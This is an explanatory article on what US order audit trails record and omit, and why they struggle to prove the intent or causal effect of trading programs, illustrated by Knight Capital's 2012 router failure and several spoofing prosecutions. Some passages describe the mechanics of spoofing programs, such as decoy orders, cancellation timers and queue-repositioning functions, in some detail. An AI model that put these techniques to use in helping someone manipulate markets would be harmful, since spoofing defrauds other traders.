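# What order-level audit trails cannot show about algorithmic intent and causation

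## What an order record contains and what it leaves out

An order-level audit trail is a time-stamped record of every order in a market, from entry to cancellation or execution. Exchanges and brokers produce it as they handle orders, and regulators use it to reconstruct a day's trading and look for manipulation. Computer programs send a large share of those orders. The trail shows what a program sent to the market, but not the program's memory, the rule it followed or why somebody ran it. When many programs react to one another within a second, the trail also does not show which of them moved the price. In several well-known cases, investigators had detailed order records and still needed other evidence or still disagreed. Operators' logs of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on other systems, present a similar difficulty.

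### The order book

An exchange keeps an electronic order book for each share it trades, which lists the unfilled buy and sell orders. A trader who sends a limit order names a quantity and the worst price he will accept. If an order on the other side already offers that price or better, the exchange matches the two immediately; if not, the new order rests in the book. The highest resting buy price is the best bid, and the lowest resting sell price is the best offer. A trader may cancel or change a resting order before it trades, and trading programs do so constantly, because a trader who leaves an order at an out-of-date price loses money to whoever reacts to the news first. Other traders can see most of the book, and many take a large surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price will fall, so an order can change what others do without trading.

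### What the Consolidated Audit Trail records

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is the US database of order events in listed shares and options across all exchanges and brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of those markets, ordered its creation after the crash of 6 May 2010, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Before that, regulators pieced events together from separate exchange records. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the release that adopted the governing Rule 613, reports that some of those records covered trades but not orders, and that some did not let regulators tell when two sets of orders came from the same customer. CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, up from 109 trillion in 2022, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the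 National Market System* (2026).

Rule 613 attaches a list of data to each "reportable event" in the life of an order. Every entry carries an order identifier and a date and time. The rest varies with the event:

| Event | What the firm or exchange reports |
|---|---|
| Receipt from a customer, or origination by the firm itself | Customer identifier, broker identifier, material terms |
| Routing to another firm, exchange or internal desk | Identifiers of sender and receiver, the desk if the route is internal, material terms |
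| Receipt of a routed order | Identifiers of sender and receiver, material terms |
| Modification or cancellation | Identifier of whoever gave the instruction, new price and remaining size, any other changed terms |
| Execution, in whole or part | Price and size, identifier of the executing exchange or broker, whether the firm acted for itself or for a customer |

The "material terms" of an order include the security, side (buy or sell), price, displayed and hidden size, order type, how long the order stays in force and any special handling instructions. A sell order also carries a mark showing whether the seller owns the shares or is selling short, and an option order includes the strike price and expiry date.

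Each firm uses its own order numbers, and the operator of the database links them so that an investigator can follow one order from the customer through several brokers to an exchange. The current reporting manual, the CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026), requires firms to time electronic events at least to the millisecond, and more finely where their own systems do. (The CAT NMS Plan is the joint agreement under which the exchanges run the database.) The identifier that a broker puts on a new order stands for an account, not a person. An early draft of the same manual (2019) gives the example of a customer with a trading account and a retirement account who appears under two identifiers. In January 2026 the SEC also ended the reporting of customers' names, addresses and dates of birth.

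### What the SEC declined to record

A trading program's algorithm state and decision logic determine how it responds to market data. The algorithm state is everything the program holds in memory when it acts, including signals, positions, parameters and timers. The decision logic is the rule, written by a programmer or learned from data, that turns this state and the incoming market data into orders. A change in state can change the orders even if the logic stays the same, and programs with different logic can send identical orders if their states are suitable.

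The SEC considered recording some of this information in 2012. One commenter asked it to capture the individual who originated each order and the system he or she used, to help trace the source of unlawful orders. The SEC replied that it did not consider the originating system "of significant enough regulatory value" to require at that time. It had also asked whether firms should identify the algorithm behind each order, which most commenters opposed. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, which represents brokers and banks, argued that algorithms change daily, so nobody would know when a changed program needed a new identifier, and that competitors might copy a firm's strategies. The SEC accepted the point about frequent change and dropped the idea. It suggested that the exchanges consider a simple flag for algorithmic orders, which might help staff sort data and "better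 evaluate potentially manipulative behavior or intent". It conceded that the trail might lack some useful information, but said regulators could ask the broker.

The same release dropped the SEC's original proposal to collect one piece of algorithm state, whether the account already held a position in the security. A trader's existing position is often the reason for his next order. Here too, the SEC expected to get the information by a follow-up request. That is a reasonable way to save money on trillions of routine entries, but it works only if the broker kept the information and can still find it. A separate US proposal addressed that weakness by calling for trading firms to preserve their source code and log files.

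### The flag for algorithmic orders

The exchanges did adopt a flag for algorithmic orders. In the June 2026 specifications, the field for handling instructions accepts the code ALG for an order that a firm received or originated "with instructions to work using a Trading Algorithm". A second code, ALGMod, shows that the customer later switched to a different algorithm or changed its settings. A third, ALGS, marks an event as part of an algorithmic strategy whose specific quantity may not be explicit. All three are yes-or-no entries, so when a customer changes a setting, ALGMod does not record which setting it was or its value.

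The flag also covers less than its name suggests, because it marks only a customer's instruction to use a particular algorithm. Under the CAT NMS Plan's guidance from the system's roll-out, *How should Industry Members populate handling instructions for orders received or originated*, a broker who receives such an instruction puts ALG on the customer's order. When the algorithm splits that order into pieces and routes them to exchanges, the broker must leave ALG off every piece. If the customer gives no such instruction and the broker's trader decides to use an algorithm, ALG does not appear on the customer's order either, though the guidance announced a later field for that case. The absence of the flag is therefore no evidence that a person chose an order's price or timing. The field for desk type doesn't help much either, because its code for a trading desk covers both a fully automatic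 trading system and a room of traders.

### The law as it stands

The CAT is changing ownership, and it has cost far more than planned. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the central database would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was about $249 million. On 27 March 2026 the SEC approved seven cost-saving measures, including changes to data storage. The exchanges' company expected the measures to save $55 million to $73 million a year in total. An amendment in December 2024 had already removed the requirement that the operator link options market makers' quotes into order histories.

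On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 613 and replace it with a new Rule 17a-26. Exchanges and brokers would report "substantially the same information" as now, but directly to the SEC or to a body it designates. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, the SEC expects the present formats and specifications to carry over, firms would have to keep their own records of what they reported for at least three years, and existing duties continue while the proposal is pending. Comments are due by 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). If the SEC adopts the rule as proposed, most of the omissions of 2012 will carry over to the new system.

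### Four questions about one event

Someone investigating a suspicious trade or a sudden price drop may want to know four things: what was done, which program did it and what state the program was in, why it was done, and how it affected the price.

The CAT is very good evidence of what was done. It records the orders, their terms, their sequence and the accounts behind them, as far as the clocks and identifiers described above allow.

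An order record contains little about the program and its state beyond the ALG codes. An investigator can sometimes work out part of the state, for example by adding up an account's trades to estimate its position, but cannot work out a forecast or a timer that existed only in the program's memory. These may be in the firm's log file, where the program records its inputs, settings, decisions and errors as it runs.

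An order's purpose is separate from the rule that produced it, because the same rule can serve different purposes. Intent here means the purpose for which an order was placed, and in law it is a state of mind that a prosecutor or regulator must prove of a person or a firm. The CAT does record a narrow kind of intention. The SEC wanted order types in the record partly because they reflect how the sender intends an order to be handled. A limit order to sell 8,000 shares at $50.03 expresses a willingness to sell at that price, but the order type does not show whether the sender hoped for a sale.

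To show that an order was a but-for cause of a price change, meaning that the change would not have happened without it, an investigator must establish what would have happened had the order been absent and everything else the same. The usual quantity of interest is price impact, the change in price that a given amount of buying or selling causes. An order record describes only what did happen. An investigator can use it to rule out an order that arrived after a price change as the cause, although expectation of the order might have caused the change. Showing that an order did cause a change requires a model of how the other traders would have behaved without it.

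### One set of messages, two programs

Suppose a share has a best bid of $50.00 and a best offer of $50.02. A firm that owns 10,000 of the shares runs a program on its own account, and the program sends two orders. Without the entries for routing and receipt, the record reads:

| Time | Event | Order | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:00.000 | Origination | A | Buy 200 at $50.00, limit |
| 10:15:00.002 | Origination | B | Sell 8,000 at $50.03, limit, seller owns the shares |
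| 10:15:00.640 | Execution | A | 200 bought at $50.00 |
| 10:15:00.940 | Cancellation | B | 8,000 remaining, none sold |

One program that produces these messages belongs to a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. Its state includes an estimate of the share's value, initially $50.01, and a target holding of 2,000 shares, well below the 10,000 it has. The program bids one cent below the estimate and offers two cents above it. While the holding exceeds the target, it makes the offer large and the bid small. It cancels any offer that is no longer at least a cent above the estimate. At 10:15:00.940 a related futures price jumps and the estimate rises to $50.04. The offer at $50.03 is now below the share's estimated value, so the program cancels it.

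The other program belongs to a spoofer, a trader who places orders intending to cancel them before they trade. The program bids for 200 shares at the best bid and shows a large sell order one cent above the best offer. When the bid fills, the program starts a 300-millisecond timer. It cancels the sell order when the timer runs out, or immediately if buyers come close to the order first. Its author hoped that other traders would see 8,000 shares for sale, expect the price to fall and sell to him at $50.00.

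The two programs produce the same four lines, and any flag for algorithmic trading would apply to both. The futures price that prompted the market maker is not in the CAT, which covers shares and options. Even a finding about purpose would not establish whether order B caused the sale. Whoever sold the 200 shares may have decided to do so before order B appeared, in which case the spoof failed, or may have sold because of the market maker's sincere offer.

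More data would help, most obviously records of repeated episodes. Suppose, for illustration, that a market maker's program cancels a large order within half a second of a fill on the other side in 20 per cent of such episodes, and a spoofer's program does so in 95 per cent. One such cancellation then multiplies the odds of spoofing by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. An investigator who initially thought that one such account in a hundred was spoofing should still put the probability below 5 per cent. Ten such cancellations in a row would multiply the odds by nearly six million, if the episodes were independent.

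The repetitions are unlikely to be independent, since one rule generates all of them. A cautious market maker's program might withdraw every quote after any fill and then work out new prices, which would produce the pattern ten times out of ten. Repetition is therefore better evidence of the rule than of its purpose. The investigator would want to know whether the large order always sits on the side opposite the one that fills, whether the sizes reverse when the firm's holding falls below its target, and how often over a year any of the large orders trades. A market maker who wants to reduce a holding should sometimes sell through the large offers, which a spoofer would be trying to avoid.

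It would also help to see what happens when the price moves the other way. If buyers push the price up towards $50.03 before order A has filled, the spoofer's program cancels the sell order, because the spoofer does not want to sell. The market maker's program leaves the order in place and sells, provided that its estimate has not changed. But a rising price is itself a common reason to raise the estimate, and then both programs cancel. The test works best in episodes where buyers approached the order while futures and other outside prices did not move, and an investigator would need data from outside the audit trail to identify them.

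## Knight Capital, 2012: a fault that only internal records explained

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares, sent the market millions of orders that nobody at the firm had intended. The SEC had to find out which program had sent the orders and why it had not stopped. It did not have to prove a hidden purpose, because it did not accuse Knight of manipulation.

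The main figures come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight's router, the program that sends orders on to exchanges, had 212 small orders from retail customers to fill. In about 45 minutes it obtained more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 for each customer order. By the end Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

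### What outsiders could see

The CAT did not exist yet, because the SEC (2012) had adopted the rule requiring it only three weeks earlier. Outside analysts worked from the public feeds of quotes and trades, which omit the traders' names.

Outside observers saw the trouble almost immediately. The data firm Nanex reported in *Knightmare on Wall Street* (2012) that its monitoring software raised alarms on hundreds of symbols from the opening bell at 9:30, and that several stocks traded more than 100 times a second. In *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012) of the New York Times compared volume on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12 per cent above that average in the first minute, 116 per cent above it by the third and six times the average at 9:58. By 10:15 it was close to normal.

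The trades also made no commercial sense. International Business Times reported that Nanex found somebody buying shares of the power company Exelon at the offer and almost immediately selling them at the bid, about 40 times a second. Each pair of trades lost about 15 cents. In *Thomas Goes Off the Rails* (2012), the brokerage Themis Trading described watching a program sell a rarely traded Wells Fargo preferred share to one bidder after another, similarly regardless of price, on volume of more than 4 million shares. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports that Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before.

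The NYSE, which knows which member firm sends each order, quickly found the source. Its chief executive said it contacted Knight within minutes of the opening. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), the call came at about 9:35.

### Explanations from the market data

It was much harder to say what had gone wrong inside Knight. Themis Trading recorded two rumours from that day. In one, somebody had meant to trade $4 billion worth of shares but had typed 4 billion shares. In the other, a program that should have spread its trades over five days had sent them all at once. HPPR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012) quoted traders who suspected that algorithms had accidentally duplicated trades.

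The NYSE was starting its Retail Liquidity Program that morning to attract small investors with better prices, and Knight had changed its software to take part. Themis Trading guessed that the change had swapped buying and selling in Knight's market-making program, so that it sold at the bid when it should have bought there, but Themis added that "only the market maker itself will know".

Nanex offered the most detailed theory, in *The Knightmare Explained*, which Tyler Durden of the blog ZeroHedge republished. It proposed that Knight had accidentally released a test program along with its new market-making software. In the laboratory, such a program would send waves of buy and sell orders to the market-making software to check its responses. It would not need to track its position, because no real money was at stake. On the live exchange, it would keep buying at the offer and selling at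 the bid. Where Knight was the only market maker in the new scheme, its own software would take the other side, which would explain the very regular trades in Exelon. Nanex interpreted two sudden drops in trading, at 9:48 and 9:52, as system restarts, and thought somebody had found and stopped the test program just before 10:00.

The theory explained a lot, and parts of it were correct. Knight's preparations for the NYSE scheme had set off the failure, the program sending the orders had no working check on how much it had traded, and Knight's staff first suspected the new software. But the SEC found no test program. The orders came from an old routine that was processing real customers' orders. A technician had left new code off a server, whereas Nanex proposed that something had been added by mistake. The SEC reported no restarts, and the 45 minutes it described ended at about 10:15.

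The mechanism the SEC described could also have produced the Exelon pattern. If one customer wanted to buy a stock and another wanted to sell it, a router that repeated both orders without limit would keep buying at the offer and selling at the bid. The SEC did not say whether this happened in Exelon.

George Michaels, the chief executive of a tax-software firm, made the closest guess. He suggested in WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* that the algorithm had failed to register fills and had kept trading when it should have shut off. He was right about the behaviour, but the public data gave readers little reason to prefer his guess to Nanex's.

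An order-level audit trail would have narrowed the possible explanations. If the CAT had been running and Knight had reported to it accurately, an investigator could have followed the 212 customer orders to the exchanges and seen the router continue to trade after it had filled them. That would have been strong evidence against the mistyped-order and test-program explanations, and for Michaels's. It would not have shown why the router failed to track how many shares it had filled. The investigator also could not have trusted every entry, because Knight's system marked short sales as sales of shares that the firm owned.

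### How the router failed

Knight disclosed little at first. In its quarterly filing of 9 August, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), it blamed trading software installed on the day of the losses and announced an internal review. A better explanation came from two people with inside knowledge, who told Bloomberg News that the installation had reactivated an old set of software (*Knight Trading Loss Linked To Dormant Software*). They also said that the old software multiplied trades by a thousand, but the SEC later found that it had no fixed multiple and did not stop.

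The SEC published its account in October 2013 as part of a settlement. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC also did not cite the document behind each finding, so the kind of record that established most of the steps below is inferred from the findings themselves.

The router, called SMARS, received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and split them into "child" orders for the exchanges. One of its routines, Power Peg, counted the shares traded by its child orders and stopped sending them when the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where a yes-or-no flag on an incoming order could still switch it on.

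In 2005 Knight wanted the counting function for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the router's code. The move disabled the count in Power Peg, and Knight did not retest the routine. If used after that, Power Peg would have kept sending 100-share orders indefinitely after the fifth fill in the example. The source code and its change history would show this defect, but seven years of order records would not, because Knight was not using Power Peg and the defect affected no orders.

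Knight's new code for the Retail Liquidity Program reused Power Peg's flag. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that setting the flag to "yes" would start the new code. The same flag on the same order now meant different things depending on which version of the software a server had. An investigator could establish that by comparing the two versions.

Knight began copying the new code to its eight servers in stages on 27 July. A technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Deployment records would reveal the omission, as would a comparison of the files on the eight servers.

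The SEC described one internal record in detail. At about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about some customers' pre-market orders, which were separate from the 212 orders. The emails referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The group had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

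The SEC called the emails a potential opportunity to find and fix the fault in time. They contained the name of the right routine, Power Peg, but the firm had stopped using it nine years earlier, and a reader would have needed to know what it was. The word "disabled" might have reassured even someone who knew. To understand the email, that person would still have had to ask why a router with new code was producing messages about Power Peg.

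After the opening, seven servers handled the retail orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders without a limit. Another part of Knight's order-handling system registered that the customers' orders had been filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS, which needed it.

The flood of orders required all of these conditions. If the counter had worked, Power Peg would have filled the customers' orders by an outdated method and then stopped. Internal records can establish that each condition was necessary without settling which failure was the most serious. The finance academic Varma (2013), in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, considered the missing test in 2005 the biggest failure and the missed server perhaps the least egregious. He also rejected the SEC's complaint that SMARS lacked its own controls, because code called only by other programs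 does not normally repeat those programs' checks. But the SEC's main example of a missing control was a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. No program upstream of SMARS could have made that comparison, and it would have caught this fault.

### The repair that made it worse

During the 45 minutes, Knight's staff had better data, including the firm's own positions, than any outsider. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account for executions that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. Senior staff saw the account grow at the opening, but it held positions from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that would stop its orders.

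The staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This was sensible, since the trouble had started on the new software's first morning. But without the new code, the flag on incoming orders switched on Power Peg on those servers as well, and the router sent even more orders.

Each explanation called for a different repair. Themis Trading's theory that buying and selling had been swapped pointed to the new code, and anyone acting on it would probably have removed that code, as Knight did. Staff following Nanex's theory would have looked for a test program that was not there. Michaels's guess about the missing count was correct, but it would not have identified the faulty server. To fix the actual fault, Knight needed to take that one server out of service or copy the new code to it.

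If each order record had identified which of the eight servers produced the order, an investigator could have seen that all the early excess orders came from a single machine. The investigator would still have needed that machine's code to understand the fault. Three weeks before the incident, the SEC had declined to require an identifier even for the originating system.

Knight could have stopped the orders without diagnosing the fault, however, because disconnecting SMARS from the market would have worked under any of these theories. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. According to the Wall Street Journal, the NYSE had to call Knight several times before the decision to shut the firm off.

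### Measuring the damage

Trading records were also good evidence of the damage to other investors. The SEC calculated that in 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20 per cent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. The NYSE could decide which trades to cancel without understanding the fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012) reported that the exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks and, in six of them, cancelled trades priced 30 per cent or more away from the opening price.

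Outsiders found Knight's own loss harder to estimate because public data do not show who ends up with which shares. Durden recalled early market speculation that the loss was $150 million to $250 million. Knight soon put it at $440 million, and in October at $461.1 million. An audit trail with account identifiers would have let a regulator estimate Knight's positions without waiting for the firm.

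In *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015) found that stocks Knight bought heavily rose by about 4 per cent during the episode, and stocks it sold heavily fell by about as much. Prices took a day to return, and for over a week large investors paid more to trade. They treat the glitch as exogenous, meaning that its cause lay outside the market. This makes it unusually easy to attribute the price moves to the orders. When a trader buys on good news, by contrast, the share may have risen anyway. The quick return of prices supports the assumption that the glitch was exogenous, but the strongest support is the SEC's account of the fault, which shows that Knight's router was not reacting to news about the companies.

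## Spoofing prosecutions: how courts have proved intent

The SEC could explain Knight's orders without asking what anyone hoped to gain from them. A prosecutor in a spoofing case has to prove intent, because the crime is placing an order with a particular intention. In the cases below, prosecutors and private plaintiffs had detailed order data, and the outcome usually depended on their other evidence.

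### What the statute prohibits

The US banned spoofing in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act amended the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures (contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date). The amendment defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". Congress left almost no record of its discussions, so courts have had to work out what the phrase covers.

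In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) interprets the intent requirement in detail for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. A prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the trader already intended to cancel the order when he placed it, but need not show that the order moved the price. A trader who places an order in good faith and changes his mind a millisecond later has not spoofed.

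The law could hardly treat cancellation alone as spoofing. Coscia's lawyers told the court that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98 per cent of their orders. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* notes that traders had criticised even the existing definition as broad enough to catch many kinds of legitimate trading.

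Some lawful orders also carry a plan for cancellation. A fill-or-kill order, for example, is cancelled unless it can trade in full immediately. Ripple distinguished such orders from spoofing because their senders want them to trade if certain conditions hold, whereas a spoofer never wants his large orders to trade. Coscia objected that this was only a difference between intending to fill an order in some circumstances and intending to cancel it in some circumstances. The objection has some force when a program places the orders, since all its cancellations follow conditions that somebody wrote in advance. But those conditions can still be evidence of intent, since a fill-or-kill order is cancelled when nobody will fill it, whereas Coscia's large orders were cancelled when somebody began to trade with them.

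### Michael Coscia's two programs

Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. In one round of trading copper futures with them, he first offered a few contracts at 32755 (in the exchange's price notation), which was above the market. He then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand look strong, and sold five contracts at 32755. Next he reversed the arrangement, bidding for five contracts at 32750 and offering a total of 184 at 32770 and then 32765. He bought the five and immediately cancelled the offers to sell the 184.

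The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned him one tick, the smallest price step, on five contracts. He repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

Futures are outside the CAT, so the trial data came from the exchanges' own records. Both sides agreed which user identities belonged to Coscia and his traders, and nobody had to argue about who had sent the orders. Ripple relied on these comparisons, drawn from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE):

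| Measure | Coscia's large orders, or all his orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders filled, CME | Large orders: 0.08% | His small orders: 35.61% |
| Share of orders filled, ICE | Large orders: 0.5% | His small orders: about 52% |
| Share of large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | Other high-frequency traders: 65% |
| Average order size as a percentage of average trade size | All orders: 1,592% | Other traders: 91% to 264% |

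Coscia accounted for 96 per cent of all cancellations of Brent oil futures on ICE during the two months he used the software there. John Redman, a compliance director at ICE, testified that traders usually have one typical order size and one cancellation rate. Coscia was the only trader Redman had examined in that period whose small and large orders had completely different cancellation rates.

The sequence of orders reveals at least as much about intent as the rates do. After selling five copper contracts, Coscia wanted to buy five back at 32750, where he had just been showing large buy orders. According to Redman, the program's usual next step was to cancel the large orders and replace them with a small one. A trader who wanted a large position would have kept the large orders, and one who wanted only five contracts had no obvious reason to bid for more.

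The order data established what Coscia did, how consistently he did it and how unusual it was, and they supported an inference about his purpose. They did not directly show when he decided to cancel the orders, which Ripple treated as the only open issue on the spoofing charge.

Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market, which Park took to mean getting a reaction from other traders' algorithms. Park designed the large orders to avoid being filled. The program cancelled them after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or when part of a large order was filled, or when the small order had filled completely.

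This testimony proved that the plan to cancel existed before the program sent any order, and it showed the court what the plan was. A market maker also writes cancellation rules in advance, but would not normally ask for a decoy. The order data confirmed that the programs worked as Park said he had designed them to.

Coscia offered a different explanation. He told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets, that he had noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. When the CFTC asked why only the large orders had a rule to avoid being filled, he replied, "that's just how it was programmed". At trial he said the rule reduced his risk. His lawyer argued that the orders were real because anybody could have traded with them while they were open.

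The jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and he received a three-year sentence. On appeal, Ripple wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing but that the evidence as a whole was enough. An appeals court asks only whether a rational jury could have convicted, so the ruling does not establish that the order data would have been enough without Park's testimony.

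The opinion suggests that the programs mattered a great deal. Coscia cited two earlier cases in which judges had rejected manipulation claims because the defendants' bids were genuine and anyone could accept them. In one, the judge refused to infer from later cancellations that the trader had never intended the orders to trade. Judge Ripple replied that neither case involved a program written specifically to create a false impression of the market while keeping the large orders from being filled.

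### Andre Flotron, who traded by hand

Andre Flotron, a precious-metals trader at UBS, entered his orders manually, so prosecutors had no such program to present against him. *Breaking Down The 2nd Criminal Spoofing Trial* (Histed, Martinez and Bond, 2018) describes a case built on several hundred examples from his trading data, chat messages, emails and testimony from two former colleagues, Mike Chan and Sergio Soler. A prosecutor summarised the alleged method as "order, trick, fill, kill". Another told the jury that "the pattern speaks for itself" and that Flotron's own trades were the best evidence of what he knew.

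The defence called this "prosecution by statistics". Flotron's lawyer said that his client had made hundreds of thousands of trades and that the government had picked out a few hundred. A defence expert testified that Chan, the government's witness, cancelled large orders at twice Flotron's rate and filled them much less often, which implied that Chan looked more like a spoofer than Flotron did. A prosecutor answered that evidence of honest trades was evidence of "the days you walk into a bank and don't rob it".

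Both criticisms were reasonable. Suppose an honest trader makes 300,000 trades and one in a thousand happens to fit the sequence of a small order, a large opposite order and a cancellation. An analyst who searches for that sequence will find 300 examples. The defence's averages, on the other hand, can hide spoofing, because a trader who spoofs only occasionally will have an ordinary overall fill rate. A better test would have compared how often the sequence occurred with how often honest trading of the same kind would produce it by chance.

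The judge dismissed all but one of the charges against Flotron because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, according to A&O Shearman's *Connecticut Jury Acquits Former Trader Of Spoofing-Related Charges* (2018). The remaining charge, conspiracy to commit commodities fraud, required proof that Flotron had agreed with somebody else to commit the fraud, so the jury did not have to decide whether he had spoofed. As Histed and colleagues recount, his lawyer pointed out that no document recorded such an agreement and that prosecutors had not asked Chan and Soler whether they had conspired with him. He also attacked the two witnesses' credibility, because both had testified in exchange for agreements not to prosecute them. The jury acquitted Flotron in April 2018 after a few hours. Bloomberg's *Ex-UBS Metals Trader Flotron Beats Spoofing Conspiracy Case* (2018) described the verdict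 as the first acquittal in a spoofing-related case since the 2010 ban.

Flotron settled a separate civil case with the CFTC for $100,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The *Final Judgment and Consent Order for Injunction*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, gives millisecond timings for two episodes. In one, on 1 July 2013, he offered one gold contract for sale and 17 seconds later bid for 111, slightly below the market. The price rose and he sold the one contract. He left the large bid in place for about half a minute while the price stayed well above it. When the price fell to within two ticks of his bid, he cancelled it in less than a second.

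A spoofer would do this to avoid buying 111 contracts. An honest trader might do the same if he saw the falling price as a reason not to buy. The second episode, from October 2013, is harder to explain innocently. Flotron was waiting to buy single contracts while offering 99 for sale. Twice, when his small order was not trading, he moved the large offer one tick closer to the market, and each time the small order filled within two seconds. He cancelled the large offer about a second after the price rose to within two ticks of it. The order data do not show what he was thinking in either episode, and his trading left no written rule for an investigator to consult.

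### Jitesh Thakkar and what a programmer knew

In 2019, Jitesh Thakkar was tried over software that his company, Edge Financial Technologies, had written for Navinder Sarao, a London trader. Sarao had pleaded guilty to spoofing and testified for the government, and his intent was not in dispute. The trial was about whether Thakkar had known what the software was for.

The software included a "back-of-book" function for orders in the E-mini, the electronically traded S&P 500 futures contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) explains how it worked. The exchange filled orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis. A trader who reduced an order kept his place in the queue, but one who increased it went to the back. Whenever enough other orders had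 joined the queue behind Sarao's, the function reduced his order by one contract and then increased it by one, which moved the whole order to the back. If someone still traded with part of the order, the function cancelled the rest.

An investigator could see the one-contract changes in an order-level audit trail and probably reconstruct the rule from them. Neither the changes nor the code would establish what the programmer understood. A government expert identified more than 1,000 spoof orders that Sarao had placed with the software, but those orders were evidence about Sarao rather than the programmer.

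Sarao's testimony helped both sides. According to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019), he said he was confident that Thakkar knew enough about trading to realise how he would use the program. The contract, which Sarao said Thakkar had drafted, reflected Sarao's wish not to be "hit" (filled) on certain orders. But Sarao conceded that the two had never agreed to spoof the market or discussed a particular trade, and that he alone decided when to use the function. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy before the defence had finished its case, because the government had not presented enough evidence of an agreement.

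Two counts of aiding and abetting remained. Thakkar said that he was not a trader, had never met Sarao in person and had simply passed the specifications to his programmers. He received none of the trading profits, only the company's fee of about $24,000. *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, a Bloomberg Law article by two Thompson Hine lawyers, reports his argument that the software had lawful uses. For instance, a trader could use it to create a fill-and-kill order on an exchange that did not offer one. Such an order trades whatever quantity it can immediately and cancels the rest.

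That use could explain why the function cancelled an order after a partial fill, but not why it kept moving orders to the back of the queue, since a trader who wants an immediate fill wants to be at the front. There may be other reasons to want a late place in the queue. However, the missing evidence was more about what Thakkar knew than about how the function was designed. The judge had also refused to instruct the jury on wilful blindness, the doctrine that covers people who strongly suspect wrongdoing and deliberately avoid confirming it. The jury split ten to two in favour of acquittal, and the judge declared a mistrial. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports that the government decided not to try Thakkar again.

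In a later civil consent order, the court found that Edge wrote the function knowing that its customer planned to spoof, a finding the jury had not reached. The evidence included emails, web meetings in which employees watched the customer demonstrate what he wanted, and a statement of work containing the words "he doesn't want to be hit". Edge agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, which do not bind anyone else. The CFTC agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar personally.

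The contrast between Thakkar and Park shows how difficult it is to infer a programmer's knowledge from a specification. Park had heard the words "decoy" and "pump", and prosecutors used his account of them to convict Coscia but did not charge Park. According to Perkins Coie, the prosecutors in Thakkar's case explained the difference by saying Park had not known Coscia intended any wrongdoing. The same request can therefore be strong evidence of the customer's intent but weak evidence of the programmer's.

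### Northwest Biotherapeutics and the question of loss

A private plaintiff must also show that the spoofing cost it money. Northwest Biotherapeutics, a Maryland company that develops cancer vaccines, is suing a group of market-making firms in New York. According to *Northwest Biotherapeutics Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by the company's lawyers at Cohen Milstein, the company alleges that the firms spoofed repeatedly between December 2017 and August 2022, and that this led it to issue more than 49 million shares at artificially low prices. The futures statute does not cover shares, so the company relies on the general laws against securities fraud and market manipulation.

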